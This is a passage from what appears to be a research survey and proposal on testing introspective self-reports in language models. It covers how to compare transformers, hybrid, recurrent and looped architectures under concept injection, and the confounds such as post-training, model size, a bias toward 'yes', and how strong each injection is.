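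Other self-ratings may not depend on a stored evaluation in this way. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight transformers with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of 100 conversations, they asked a model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They also measured the state with a probe during the model's previous response and at the start of its answer to the rating question.

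The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when taken before the question and 13.6% when taken after it. The 13.6% may be partly inflated because the later reading comes from the same forward pass that produces the rating.

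Martorell and Bianchi then tested whether the models used their earlier state when giving a rating. In LLaMA 3B, they steered wellbeing either during the conversation before the question or only from the question onwards. Steering before the question changed the rating by −0.01 points, although it greatly changed the earlier probe reading. Steering from the question onwards changed the rating by 0.47 points. Interest and impulsivity gave similar results, but for focus, steering before the question had 29% of the effect of steering throughout.

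This contrasts with Kumaran and colleagues' results for confidence. One possible explanation is that models routinely evaluate an answer as they write it, but nothing similar would lead them to store a summary of their "wellbeing". If a wellbeing rating mostly reflects the model's state after the question, it is effectively an immediate report, so memory differences between architectures should hardly affect it.

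Asking about confidence could do more harm to the state of a recurrent model than to that of a transformer. The question leaves a transformer's cache intact, so if the transformer ignores its earlier state, it has failed to retrieve information that is still there. In Mamba, every token of the question also changes the memory. An experimenter should therefore record the state before asking, include a neutral question as a control, and restore a saved copy of the state before the conversation continues.

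### Judging answers in a looped transformer

Besides their work on injected concepts, Chen and colleagues tested whether extra loops improve Ouro's judgement of answers. They ran versions of Ouro with one to eight loops on two tasks. In the safety task, the model judged 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe replies from a public dataset. In the mathematics task, it judged 2,000 correct and 2,000 incorrect solutions by Qwen3-235B, all to problems that Qwen solved 40% to 60% of the time, so a problem's difficulty gave little clue to whether a solution was correct. Because both tasks were evenly balanced, always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

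One study compared Ouro's stated verdicts with those of probes trained on its activations 80% of the way through the layers. With more loops, the stated verdicts tended to improve, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap between them therefore narrowed, but only part of the change came from better reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stated accuracy rises from 60% to 66% and probe accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The gap shrinks by 10 points, from 20 to 10, and 4 of those 10 come from the probe's decline.

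A less accurate probe does not prove that the information is gone, since a simple classifier may miss information that has changed form. As in the injection test, the results beyond four loops also come from outside Ouro's normal range. The larger problem for studying introspection is that Ouro did not write any of the answers it judged, so the experiment measures how well it checks answers in general. That ability may improve with extra computation even if introspection does not.

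When researchers read token probabilities after each loop, a change in apparent confidence between loops could come from the output layer. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that the calibration of these probabilities drifts with depth in models trained at one fixed depth, but not in Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of loops. The problem should be smaller in Ouro, because Wang and Reid found that its end-of-loop states are close to finished predictions.

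### A probe on Ouro's early reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined whether Ouro's hidden states can be used to predict that an answer will be wrong before the model gives it. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter version with extra reinforcement learning, on synthetic logic questions. A probe was applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

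Much of this advantage seems to come from the difficulty of the question. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin gave the comparison method six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. These facts and token confidence together reached an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states to the facts and token confidence gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

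However, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it did so in 71% overall, but in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner and only 52% of the rest. The probe may therefore be detecting signs that the model is moving quickly to an answer.

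Those signs are also largely visible in the text. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe, scoring 0.770 against the probe's 0.758 on the first set and 0.719 against 0.740 on the pairs from the second. Tests on school mathematics problems and on another version of Ouro were inconclusive about whether the probe works within questions there.

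The study does not show that Ouro uses the signal. Steering along directions derived from probes did not consistently improve its answers, so Kirin calls the signal "proto-introspection". The signal does not require looping, since a similar probe also ranked candidate answers in MiniCPM, an ordinary transformer.

Looping makes it possible to see when a signal of answer quality appears. In a separate test, a probe at layer 8 of Ouro picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, against 28% by chance. A probe trained on the last loop also worked fairly well on the first. An injected concept may fade between Ouro's loops, but information about an answer's quality can survive, probably because each loop can recompute it from the text.

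This rise seems to conflict with the drop in probe accuracy that Chen and colleagues found, but the two studies used different tasks and probed different layers. Kirin's loop-by-loop probes read layers in the first half of the network, while Chen and colleagues' probes read a late layer and covered up to eight loops. A second pass may add information to early layers and remove some from late ones. Probing both depths on the same answers, with no more than four loops, would test this.

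Kirin did not collect confidence ratings from Ouro. An experimenter could interrupt Ouro after the same 48 tokens, ask for a rating, and compare it with the probe, the difficulty estimate and the text-reading model. If Ouro's ratings separated right from wrong answers to the same question better than the text-reading model did, they would probably draw on something that an outside reader lacks. Varying the number of loops only while Ouro produces the rating would then show whether looping helps Ouro report what the reader lacks.

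## What besides architecture could produce a difference?

On an injection test, two hybrids can differ more from each other than one of them differs from a transformer. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, the hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported 28% of injected concepts, while Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller hybrid from the same family, reported 2.7%. Gemma-3-27B, a transformer, reported 45%. Someone who compared only the smaller hybrid with Gemma would have found a gap of 42 points and might have attributed it to the hybrid's recurrent layers.

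Released models of different designs usually also differ in post-training, size, training text and tokenizer, and the test can suit one design better than another. Some of these differences lower a recurrent model's score and others raise it, but we can't assume they cancel out.

### Post-training and training text

Differences in post-training mostly bias comparisons against state-space models. Many available state-space models are base models, and OLMo, a transformer, could not detect injections until it was trained with DPO. A base Mamba model's failure to detect them is therefore not evidence that recurrence impairs introspection.

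The best remedy is to give both models the same SFT and DPO. One may still be more inclined to deny having injected thoughts, so the experimenter should also record the log odds of "yes", the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). Suppose one model's log odds average −6 on clean trials and −4 on injected ones, and another's average −1 and +1. The first model always answers "no" and the second often answers "yes", but if their log odds vary equally from trial to trial, both models separate the two kinds of trial equally well. An AUROC calculated from the log odds would show this. Where post-training isn't possible, the experimenter should compare base models only with other base models.

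Differences in training text could also affect the results. Lindsey points out that models don't undergo concept injection during training, but the training text of newer models may describe it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues greatly increased one Qwen model's response to injections by adding a document on introspection to the prompt, and training on similar text might have a similar effect. The pure Mamba models and Pythia were trained on the Pile, which predates this research, so any such effect would favour recent hybrids over both.

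The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without such text. Training both architectures on the same data would remove the problem. If that isn't possible, the experimenter could put the same explanation of concept injection in every model's prompt and check beforehand whether each model can describe the technique.

### Size and the push towards "yes"

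Pure Mamba models are also small, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters in the ones Wang and Reid tested. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Llama models had to identify which of several sentences had received an injection, a task where guessing would score 20%. At its best setting, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing, while the 3-billion and 8-billion models reached about 65% and 88%. Comparing a small Mamba model with a large transformer would therefore make recurrence look harmful even if it had no effect.

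Training on the task can reverse this order. The same researchers fine-tuned the three models to locate injections among ten sentences, and average accuracy over all the layers and strengths they tested rose as follows:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

One possible reason for a difference is that the training injected vectors only at layers 0 to 15, which is all of the smallest model but only half of the largest, while the test covered every model's full depth. An identical recipe may therefore not give two architectures equivalent training. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may also install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had.

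Small models can also appear to succeed at detection when they have detected nothing. The same paper measures how far an injection moves a model's preference for "yes" over "no":

```
shift = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection
      − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without injection
```

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers calculated how far the injection shifted the logits towards "yes" for a question about injected thoughts and for questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally in both cases. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.006 on average.

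In *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest injection at the first layer raised the preference for "yes" by 3.19 on the injection question and by 3.22 on the false ones. Both papers describe this effect as a problem in small models, but their measurements come from only one, Llama-3.1-8B.

Other researchers have found little sign of such a push. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, six models with 4 to 35 billion parameters said "yes" to false factual questions no more often with an injection than without one. But that study counted answers, which can hide a shift in the logits. If a model starts with log odds of −4, a push of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 27%. If it starts at −10, as it might for an absurd question, the same push raises the probability only to 0.1%, and a count of answers would probably miss it.

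Control questions should therefore resemble the real one and start from similar log odds. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* includes some that resemble it. With a strong injection at layer 30, 29% of Qwen3-235B's coherent answers affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Claims of an injected thought were more common than either, so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain all of the model's detections. In a comparison of architectures, that push would inflate the score of whichever model it affected more.

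### Asking where instead of whether

A forced choice between positions avoids this problem, because a push towards "yes" cannot help a model choose between sentence 3 and sentence 7. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences and injected a concept vector at the tokens of one of them. They began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and compared the model's scores for the ten sentence numbers. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for one number could not raise overall accuracy either.

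With injection at layer 2 of 32, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and fell to chance or below from layer 11. In a second task, the model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. It was right up to 83% of the time with injection at layer 3, but accuracy averaged 47% with injection at layers 15 to 30, no better than guessing.

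Hahami and colleagues attribute the layer effect to the number of layers the model needs to use the injected signal. When they injected at layer 2 in a version with five sentences, the last token's attention increased most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3, on every trial. The right answer emerged more slowly, with logit lens accuracy rising from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. Later layers also gradually weakened the signal, so a late injection left the model too few layers to use it.

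Because the researchers supplied the "yes", their test cannot show detection. The task that Zou and colleagues gave to three transformers can test for it because it includes a "none" option. In one control, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the models' success. In another, writing the concept word in place of a candidate token, with no injection, also gave low accuracy.

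Even so, the choice of labels could reverse a comparison:

| Model | Digits in order | Number words, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 39% |

Llama locates injections much better than Qwen with ordered digits and much worse with shuffled number words. Averaging over several sets of labels, as Zou and colleagues also did, makes the comparison less likely to depend on the choice of labels.

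Locating an injection is especially hard for a model with a compressed state. Both teams traced this ability to attention heads that attend to particular earlier tokens. A pure Mamba model has no attention heads and must rely on what its state has kept. So although forced choice removes one bias, it introduces a different one, against recurrent models.

The experimenter can reduce this bias by using two sentences instead of ten, or by asking the question before showing the sentences. They should report accuracy separately for each position, since a memory problem would mostly affect the early ones. They could also adapt the visible-word control for delayed reports by asking which sentence contains an odd word.

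Another option doesn't require the model to remember positions. Experimenters could ask the model to answer "A" if it detects an injection and "B" if it doesn't, and swap the letters on half the trials. A push towards either letter would then cancel out.

### Is the model detecting noise?

Swapping letters does not answer the objection that models respond to raised entropy, not to an injected thought. An injected vector disturbs the model's computation and may make its predictions less certain. A model that normally answers "no" with near certainty would then move towards an even split, making "yes" more likely even though the model had detected nothing. On questions it normally answers "yes", the same disturbance would make "no" more likely. If the objection is right, the architecture whose predictions are easiest to disturb will look the most introspective.

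One result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* fits this account. The study altered activations in eight transformers, for example by rescaling them or adding noise, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials in two of the models, their answers distinguished the two conditions about as well as chance (AUROC 0.5007). Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence was lower on altered trials (AUROC 0.647). A model could state lower confidence simply because its computation had become noisier.

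Other results count against general uncertainty as the explanation. Before injection, Hahami and colleagues' model had a preference of −3.96 on the injection question, strongly favouring "no". Injections at layer 8 and later made that preference slightly stronger. On trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on clean trials. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection substantially lowered this ratio. General uncertainty should have raised it on both kinds of question.

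The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' nine-concept test are even harder to explain by entropy, because a model's level of uncertainty alone doesn't indicate whether the concept is "programming" or "bread". This argument applies only to identifying the concept, and entropy could still contribute to the model's "yes" answer.

Random vectors may not be an adequate control for noise. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B reported 45% of concept injections and none of 150 random injections of the same relative length. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* argues that a random direction disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of equal length, because it has little in common with the directions the model uses. The difference in reports may therefore have arisen because the random vectors caused less noise.

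Lindsey suggests that models have an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what is expected in context. Zou and colleagues would count a report based on this detector as introspection if it is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the activation change into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model also represents its own state. A comparison of architectures need not settle this dispute, but it must distinguish an anomaly detector from mere uncertainty about the answer.

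An experimenter can test whether uncertainty explains the shift in a model's answers by inverting the question to ask whether the trial was free of injections, and comparing it with a factual question to which the model says "yes" with the same log odds. Uncertainty should move both answers towards "no" by about the same amount, so any extra movement on the inverted question needs another explanation.

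### Competence

A model can fail an introspection test because it cannot follow the instructions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* required answers in a fixed data format, and in a trial run Mistral-7B gave unreadable reports 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the condition. In the main experiment, the way researchers scored such answers affected the result far more than any detection did. They measured discrimination with d′, the distance between the rates of correct detections and false alarms in standard deviations. It was 0.004 when they dropped pairs with unreadable answers and −0.122 when they counted those answers as reporting no change.

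This bias works against weaker models, which at present are usually the pure Mamba ones. Without any intervention, Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Nemotron correctly answered 20, 25, 27 and 49 of Wang and Reid's 90 two-step questions. They rank in the same order on naming concepts injected into their states. General competence may contribute to that ranking, but it can hardly explain why Mamba-3 named 49 words and Mamba-2 only 4, since Mamba-3 answered just two more questions correctly.

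Reading the scores of the first answer token avoids most formatting failures. A trained copy of the model can serve as a positive control. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 400 directions correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials with directions it had not seen. A simple probe also recognised altered activations with 96% accuracy in the original Qwen and 75% in Mistral, so the information was present even though the models' answers did not reflect it.

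In Mamba, a probe on the recurrent state just before the answer would show whether a trace of the injection had survived. If it had, and a fine-tuned copy could report the injection, the original model's failure to report it would reflect a lack of training more than a limit of its architecture.

### Prompt wording and tokenizers

The usual prompt contains a statement that is false for some of these models. Hahami and colleagues introduce the experimenter as a researcher studying "transformer-based language models like you". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' helpful document likewise describes how a transformer uses its past states, but Mamba uses its past states differently.

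Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this mismatch. A base Mamba model trained on the Pile is unlikely to have learned what its own architecture is, so the word may not affect its answers. A post-trained hybrid might have learned this, and the false premise could make it more likely to answer "no". Writing "language models like you" for every model would remove the mismatch. Testing each model with "transformer-based", "state-space" and neutral wording would show whether the word has any effect.

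Tokenizers affect which concepts a test includes. Wang and Reid scored only words that form a single token, which is probably why some of their models faced 99 injected words and others 101. That difference is negligible, but when they tested replacing one category member with another, the number of usable trials ranged from 335 for Mamba-2 to 728 for Mamba-3, partly because of the single-token requirement. If a tokenizer splits rare words, the remaining words are common ones, which may be easier or harder to name. Experimenters should use only words that are single tokens in every model, or score the probability of the whole word.

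The tokenizer also affects how many steps a recurrent model must retain information. If one tokenizer turns a passage into 100 tokens and another turns it into 130, a layer that retains 99% of an earlier trace per token keeps 37% of it over the passage with the first tokenizer and 27% with the second. Researchers should therefore match delays in tokens as well as words.

### Matching the dose

Injection strength is the hardest thing to equate. Wang and Reid made their vectors eight times as long as the average activation in both the residual stream and the recurrent state, but they warn that lengths at the two sites are not comparable measures of dose. A vector in the state also builds up over several tokens and reaches the output through different weights.

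Even within the residual stream, injected vectors of the same relative length can have very different effects. In the middle blocks of Mamba-3, a single coordinate accounts for about 94% of the stream's squared length, so the other coordinates together have a length of √0.06, or about 0.24 times the total. An injected vector that is nominally eight times as long as the stream, but lies mostly in those other coordinates, is about 33 times as long as the activity already there. In Nemotron, the largest coordinate accounts for only about 20% of the squared length, so the vector would be 9 times as long. Mamba-3's low score after residual injection could therefore be due to an injection that was too strong.

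The best relative strength varies between models too. *Did I See It or Think It?* found it to be 0.2 times the activation's length for Gemma-3-27B and 1.3 times for the hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Testing both at 0.2 might have made the hybrid look incapable.

A better approach is to match injections by their effect on the model's predictions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this for random control vectors using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If `P` and `Q` are the next-token probabilities without and with the injection, it is:

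```
M = (P + Q) / 2
JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)
```

The divergence is 0 if the injection changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no tokens in common. For example, if an injection changes the probabilities of two words from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09. In Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence for the study's random control closely matched that for the real intervention (0.231 against 0.234). In Mistral-7B, it was about 40% too high (0.080 against 0.057), so researchers need to check the match for each model.

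The same method could equate doses between architectures and injection sites:

1. Choose neutral passages that have nothing to do with introspection or the injected concepts.
2. Inject each vector at several strengths and measure the average divergence, using only positions where a new word begins, because different tokenizers split words differently.
3. Measure it as many tokens after the injection as the model's answer will come in the real test, since a state injection may fade or accumulate in between.
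4. Find the strengths that give each model the same few levels of divergence, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and run the introspection test at those strengths.

Two injections can produce equal divergence even if one makes "bread" much more likely and the other garbles the text. The experimenter should therefore also record how much each injection raises the probability of the concept word on the neutral passages.

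The injection layer should be chosen with similar care, because a model tested at more layers has more chances of a lucky result. *Did I See It or Think It?* chose Gemma's layer and strength using 50 concepts and then tested 100 others. Gemma detected and named 38% of the first group and 33% of the second without reporting the concepts as visible in the image. A comparison between models should use the 33% figure, since those concepts weren't used to choose the settings.

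Low doses are especially informative. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* proposes estimating how far a model's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate as the divergence approaches zero. If a model still detects injections that leave its predictions on neutral text practically unchanged, a general rise in entropy is unlikely to explain the detection.

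## Which models are matched closely enough to test, and how?

Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has recurrent layers, are the most closely matched large pair. They share most of their training, and their developers post-trained both, which gives them some chance of detecting an injected concept. Families of smaller models are better matched and include looped and purely recurrent models, but nearly all of these are base models with about a billion parameters or fewer, which are the least likely to detect an injected concept. For a full experiment, researchers could start with the Olmo pair and then train a new family of mid-sized models, with several training runs per architecture.

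### Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B

Olmo 3 7B uses two kinds of attention. In three of every four layers, a token can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and in the fourth it can attend to the whole text. Merrill and colleagues made Olmo Hybrid by replacing the short-range layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeping the full-attention layers. The two models have the same tokenizer and similar training, but some differences remain:

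| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Pretraining text | 5.9 trillion tokens, original mix | 5.5 trillion tokens, improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning rate | falls in hand-set stages | falls along a cosine curve |
| Position codes in attention | kept | removed late in training |

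The difference in data is probably minor, since Merrill and colleagues saw similar early trends when they trained a hybrid on the original mix. The position codes matter more. Attention uses them to track where each token is in the text, and Olmo Hybrid's developers removed them because its recurrent layers already convey order. If one model located an injection more accurately than the other, the missing codes could be the reason, so the pair is better suited to testing whether models detect an injection than whether they can locate it.

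Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both have SFT and DPO checkpoints, and their instruction-tuning and DPO data were identical. An earlier SFT stage on long reasoning texts included some extra tool-use examples for the hybrid. But two architectures may not learn the same amount from the same preference data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DPO raised Olmo 3 from 51.0% to 69.3% and Olmo Hybrid only from 47.3% to 57.3%, though the hybrid finished 13 points ahead on AlpacaEval, which rates the quality of chat replies. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the data, designed for Olmo 3, suits the hybrid less well.

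The two base models make very similar predictions. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* compares their prediction errors on each token of the same prose, code and markup. In prose, the hybrid assigned the correct next token about 4% more probability on average than the transformer did when that token was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it was a function word, such as "the". This advantage nearly disappeared on long repeated passages, where the next token has already appeared in the text.

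The researchers also put 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler between a clue and the word that depended on it. The hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role and which object had which property, while the transformer was better at closing brackets and tags. If the hybrid failed to report an injection after a similar delay, generally poor memory probably wouldn't be the reason.

This comparison also suggests improving the visible-word control for delayed tests. Repeating a visible word is a copying task, and the hybrid has almost no advantage at copying. The experimenter should also ask about the word's meaning, for example whether it named a food.

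### Smaller families

Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data, optimizer settings and evaluation for all of them. The models were matched on number of layers, number of heads and width, so their parameter counts still differ somewhat. At the largest size, the three designs had almost equal average errors on a set of benchmarks: 0.682 bits per byte for the transformer, 0.677 for the recurrent model and 0.669 for the hybrid. A pure Mamba-2 model scored 2.388, so much worse that we could learn little about recurrence from any failure at introspection.

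Models with similar averages can still differ in memory. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), a summary from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that the 1-billion-parameter recurrent model did worse than the transformer and the hybrid on repeated tokens. On meaningful words that were not repeats, the recurrent model and the hybrid both did better than the transformer.

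In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 open models with different amounts of attention, at 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They used six recurrent designs, either alone or with one attention layer for every 3, 6, 12 or 24 recurrent layers, and ordinary transformers as a baseline. The amount of attention made little difference to general language modelling, but models with more of it were much better at recalling facts from the prompt. If compression impairs delayed self-reports, they should improve as attention increases, while immediate reports stay level. A graded result like this would be more convincing than a difference between two models.

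Waleffe and colleagues had already built a hybrid of this size in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba-2 and attention layers. Wang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that purely recurrent models lag behind transformers at retrieving information from long texts, a weakness hybrids are meant to fix.

Licakova, Schmidinger and colleagues (*Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, 2026) trained an ordinary transformer and a looped one with exactly the same number of parameters, 406.37 million. Both have 24 layers and were trained on about 5 billion tokens, but the looped model runs its layers six times, using about six times as much computation per token. Their looped hybrids have 965 million to 1.47 billion parameters, so they are not matched in size.

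Licakova and colleagues also trained looped models in which some loops reuse the keys and values of earlier loops. One stores two sets per layer instead of six and predicts text about as well as the full looped model. Looping might help with delayed reports partly because later loops cache a more fully processed state. If so, a model that stores keys and values from fewer loops should lose some of the advantage, and comparing this variant with the full looped model could test that. However, these models are too weak for the test. The best model with shared caches solved only 2.4% of a set of school mathematics problems by majority vote over eight attempts.

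Comparisons within a well-matched family can still be misleading if the training settings favour one design. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder et al., 2026) compared standard attention with four recurrent designs in models of 350 million parameters. Switching the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, from AdamW to Muon consistently reduced the final prediction error in its matched comparisons. A recurrent model trained with Muon and a transformer trained with AdamW would therefore not be a matched pair, even with identical data.

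Architectures also come with extra components. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained several designs on synthetic tasks that each isolate one skill. Mamba-2 includes a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Without it, Mamba-2 performed no better than a simpler recurrent design. So a difference between Mamba-2 and a transformer might come from the convolution rather than the recurrent state. To address this, Allen-Zhu added similar mixing layers to every model.

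Even with those layers, transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long as the recurrent models could. The recurrent models' states had far more room than the tasks required, so Allen-Zhu attributes the gap to errors that build up as a recurrent model compresses and retrieves information. A recurrent model might likewise lose information about an injection that its state could easily hold.

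### Converting a trained transformer

Researchers can also get a matched pair by converting a trained transformer. They can replace some of its attention layers with recurrent ones, keep the remaining weights, and train the new model to reproduce the original's predictions. They can also make a looped model by running a block of existing layers several times and continuing training. Conversion takes much less compute than pretraining, and it can start from a large chat model that already detects injections.

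Comparing a transformer with a copy converted to use recurrent layers leaves several things uncontrolled. The converted model gets extra training and inherits MLPs that were trained alongside attention. In Gemma, detection of injected thoughts depends mainly on MLPs, so a converted Gemma might keep an ability that a recurrent model would never have developed. The test would show whether recurrent layers can support an existing detection circuit, but not whether they help or hinder its formation. And because the converted model learns to imitate the original, it may copy the original's denials of injected thoughts without copying whatever produced them.

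A sham conversion would control for the extra training. The experimenter would replace the same attention layers with new, randomly initialised attention layers and train them on the same text. If the sham model also lost its ability to detect injections, disruption would explain the loss better than recurrence. For a looped conversion, the equivalent control is the original model with the same extra training but no loops. The training text should exclude injection trials, so that neither model can learn the original's responses to them.

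### Matching against size

| Models | Size | Architectures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | transformer, hybrid | one pretraining run each, small differences in recipe |
| Merrill and colleagues' smaller models | 60 million to 1 billion | transformer, hybrid, recurrent | small base models |
| Wang and colleagues | 340 million and 1.3 billion | transformer, hybrid, recurrent | small base models |
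| Cerruti and colleagues | mostly 350 million | transformer, hybrid, recurrent | small base models |
| Licakova and colleagues | 406 million | ordinary and looped transformer | little training, one run each |

The best-matched models are poorly suited to a detection test. Base models have so far failed to tell injected trials from clean ones, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama could not locate an injection better than chance. If every model in a small family scored zero, architecture would appear to make no difference even if it did.

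The Olmo pair has a different limitation. Even if compression hurts introspective accuracy, hybrids should stay close to transformers because they also have attention layers, which keep a cache. A tie between the two Olmo models would therefore be consistent with compression hurting accuracy and with architecture hardly mattering.

Experimenters can make the comparison more informative by preventing the full-attention layers in both models from attending to the injected tokens. Any information about the injection must then first pass through the layers where the models differ, which use short-range attention in Olmo 3 and recurrent states in Olmo Hybrid.

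### An experiment in two stages

The first stage uses the Olmo pair to check that detection occurs and to settle the practical details. The second stage trains four models from scratch: a transformer, a looped transformer, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer, and a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model. Each would have 3 billion parameters, since Llama 3B could locate injections well above chance. Each would train on 480 billion tokens, or 160 per parameter, the same ratio as in Merrill and colleagues' smaller models.

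All four models would share the same data, tokenizer, optimizer, position codes and short convolutions. The experimenter would tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, using the same number of attempts for each. The looped model would run four loops, with a training loss on each loop, as Ouro did.

Every model then gets the same SFT and the same 5,000 preference pairs, because Macar and colleagues produced detection in OLMo with that number. The two Olmo models learned different amounts from identical data, so the experimenter should save a copy of each model after every 1,000 pairs and measure how often it favours the better reply in pairs it wasn't trained on. The main comparison would use the models trained on all 5,000 pairs. A second would use copies that scored equally well on this measure.

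Before the main test, the experimenter should pilot each model on 100 concepts to choose the injection layer and strength, matching strengths across models by their effect on neutral text. If the transformer cannot detect injections in the pilot, the experimenter should improve the prompt or the post-training before continuing.

### Injecting into the residual stream and the memory

The first injection site is the residual stream, which all the models have. The second is each model's memory: the key-value cache in the transformers, the recurrent state in the Gated DeltaNet model, and either of these in the hybrid. In the looped model, the experimenter would inject into either the residual stream or the cache, at the second loop in one condition and at the last loop in another.

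Caches and states look very different, but the same kind of edit works in both. The experimenter can add a concept vector `δ` to the value that the layer stores for token t. At a later token j, the layer's output changes by:

```
attention:       a_jt δ
Gated DeltaNet:  (k_tᵀ P q_j) δ
```

Here `a_jt` is token j's attention weight on token t, assuming the weights stay fixed, and `P` is the product of all the decay and correction steps between the two tokens. In both designs the concept comes back as `δ` times a number, but in Gated DeltaNet that number usually shrinks as more text intervenes. The experimenter can compute `δ` from the layer's values the way Lindsey computes steering vectors from the residual stream.

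The Olmo pair allows an unusually direct comparison because each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid replaces a short-range attention layer at the same depth in Olmo 3. The experimenter could edit one of these matched pairs of layers and, as a check, a full-attention layer that both models have. All delays should stay well below 4,096 tokens because Olmo 3's short-range layers cannot reach the edited values beyond that distance.

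Rounding errors are another concern. Olmo Hybrid's benchmark scores fell sharply under some default software settings, and Merrill and colleagues suspect that small numerical errors build up over repeated state updates. Storing the state in 32-bit precision brought the scores back to a similar level. Introspection tests should also store the state in 32-bit precision, or researchers may mistake rounding errors for forgetting.

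### Asking at once and after a delay

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes three conditions that suit this experiment. In the immediate condition, the question follows the injection before the model has written anything. In the delayed condition, the model first completes an ordinary task, then answers the question with the task and its own response still visible. The masked-context condition hides both, so the model cannot use its own text as evidence of the injection.

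The study tested three models and found no sign of detection in either condition that it scored. d′, which is zero when a model cannot tell altered trials from unaltered ones, was 0.017 in the immediate condition and 0.026 in the masked-context condition, both compatible with zero. The result was the same whether the researchers altered the residual stream, an attention head or a single learned feature, and whether they did so at layer 8 or layer 31.

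These results are a reason for caution, but they don't show that concept injection would fail, because the interventions did not insert a recognisable concept. The study also did not test how reports change over time, because its masked-context condition hid the text without adding a delay before the question.

Masking also makes architectures hard to compare. An experimenter can block a transformer's attention to the task text, but a recurrent model has already mixed that text into its state. The best substitute is to have every model read the same neutral passage after the injection ends, instead of writing a response, and then ask the question. The visible text is then identical on injected and clean trials, so it gives no clue about the injection in any architecture.

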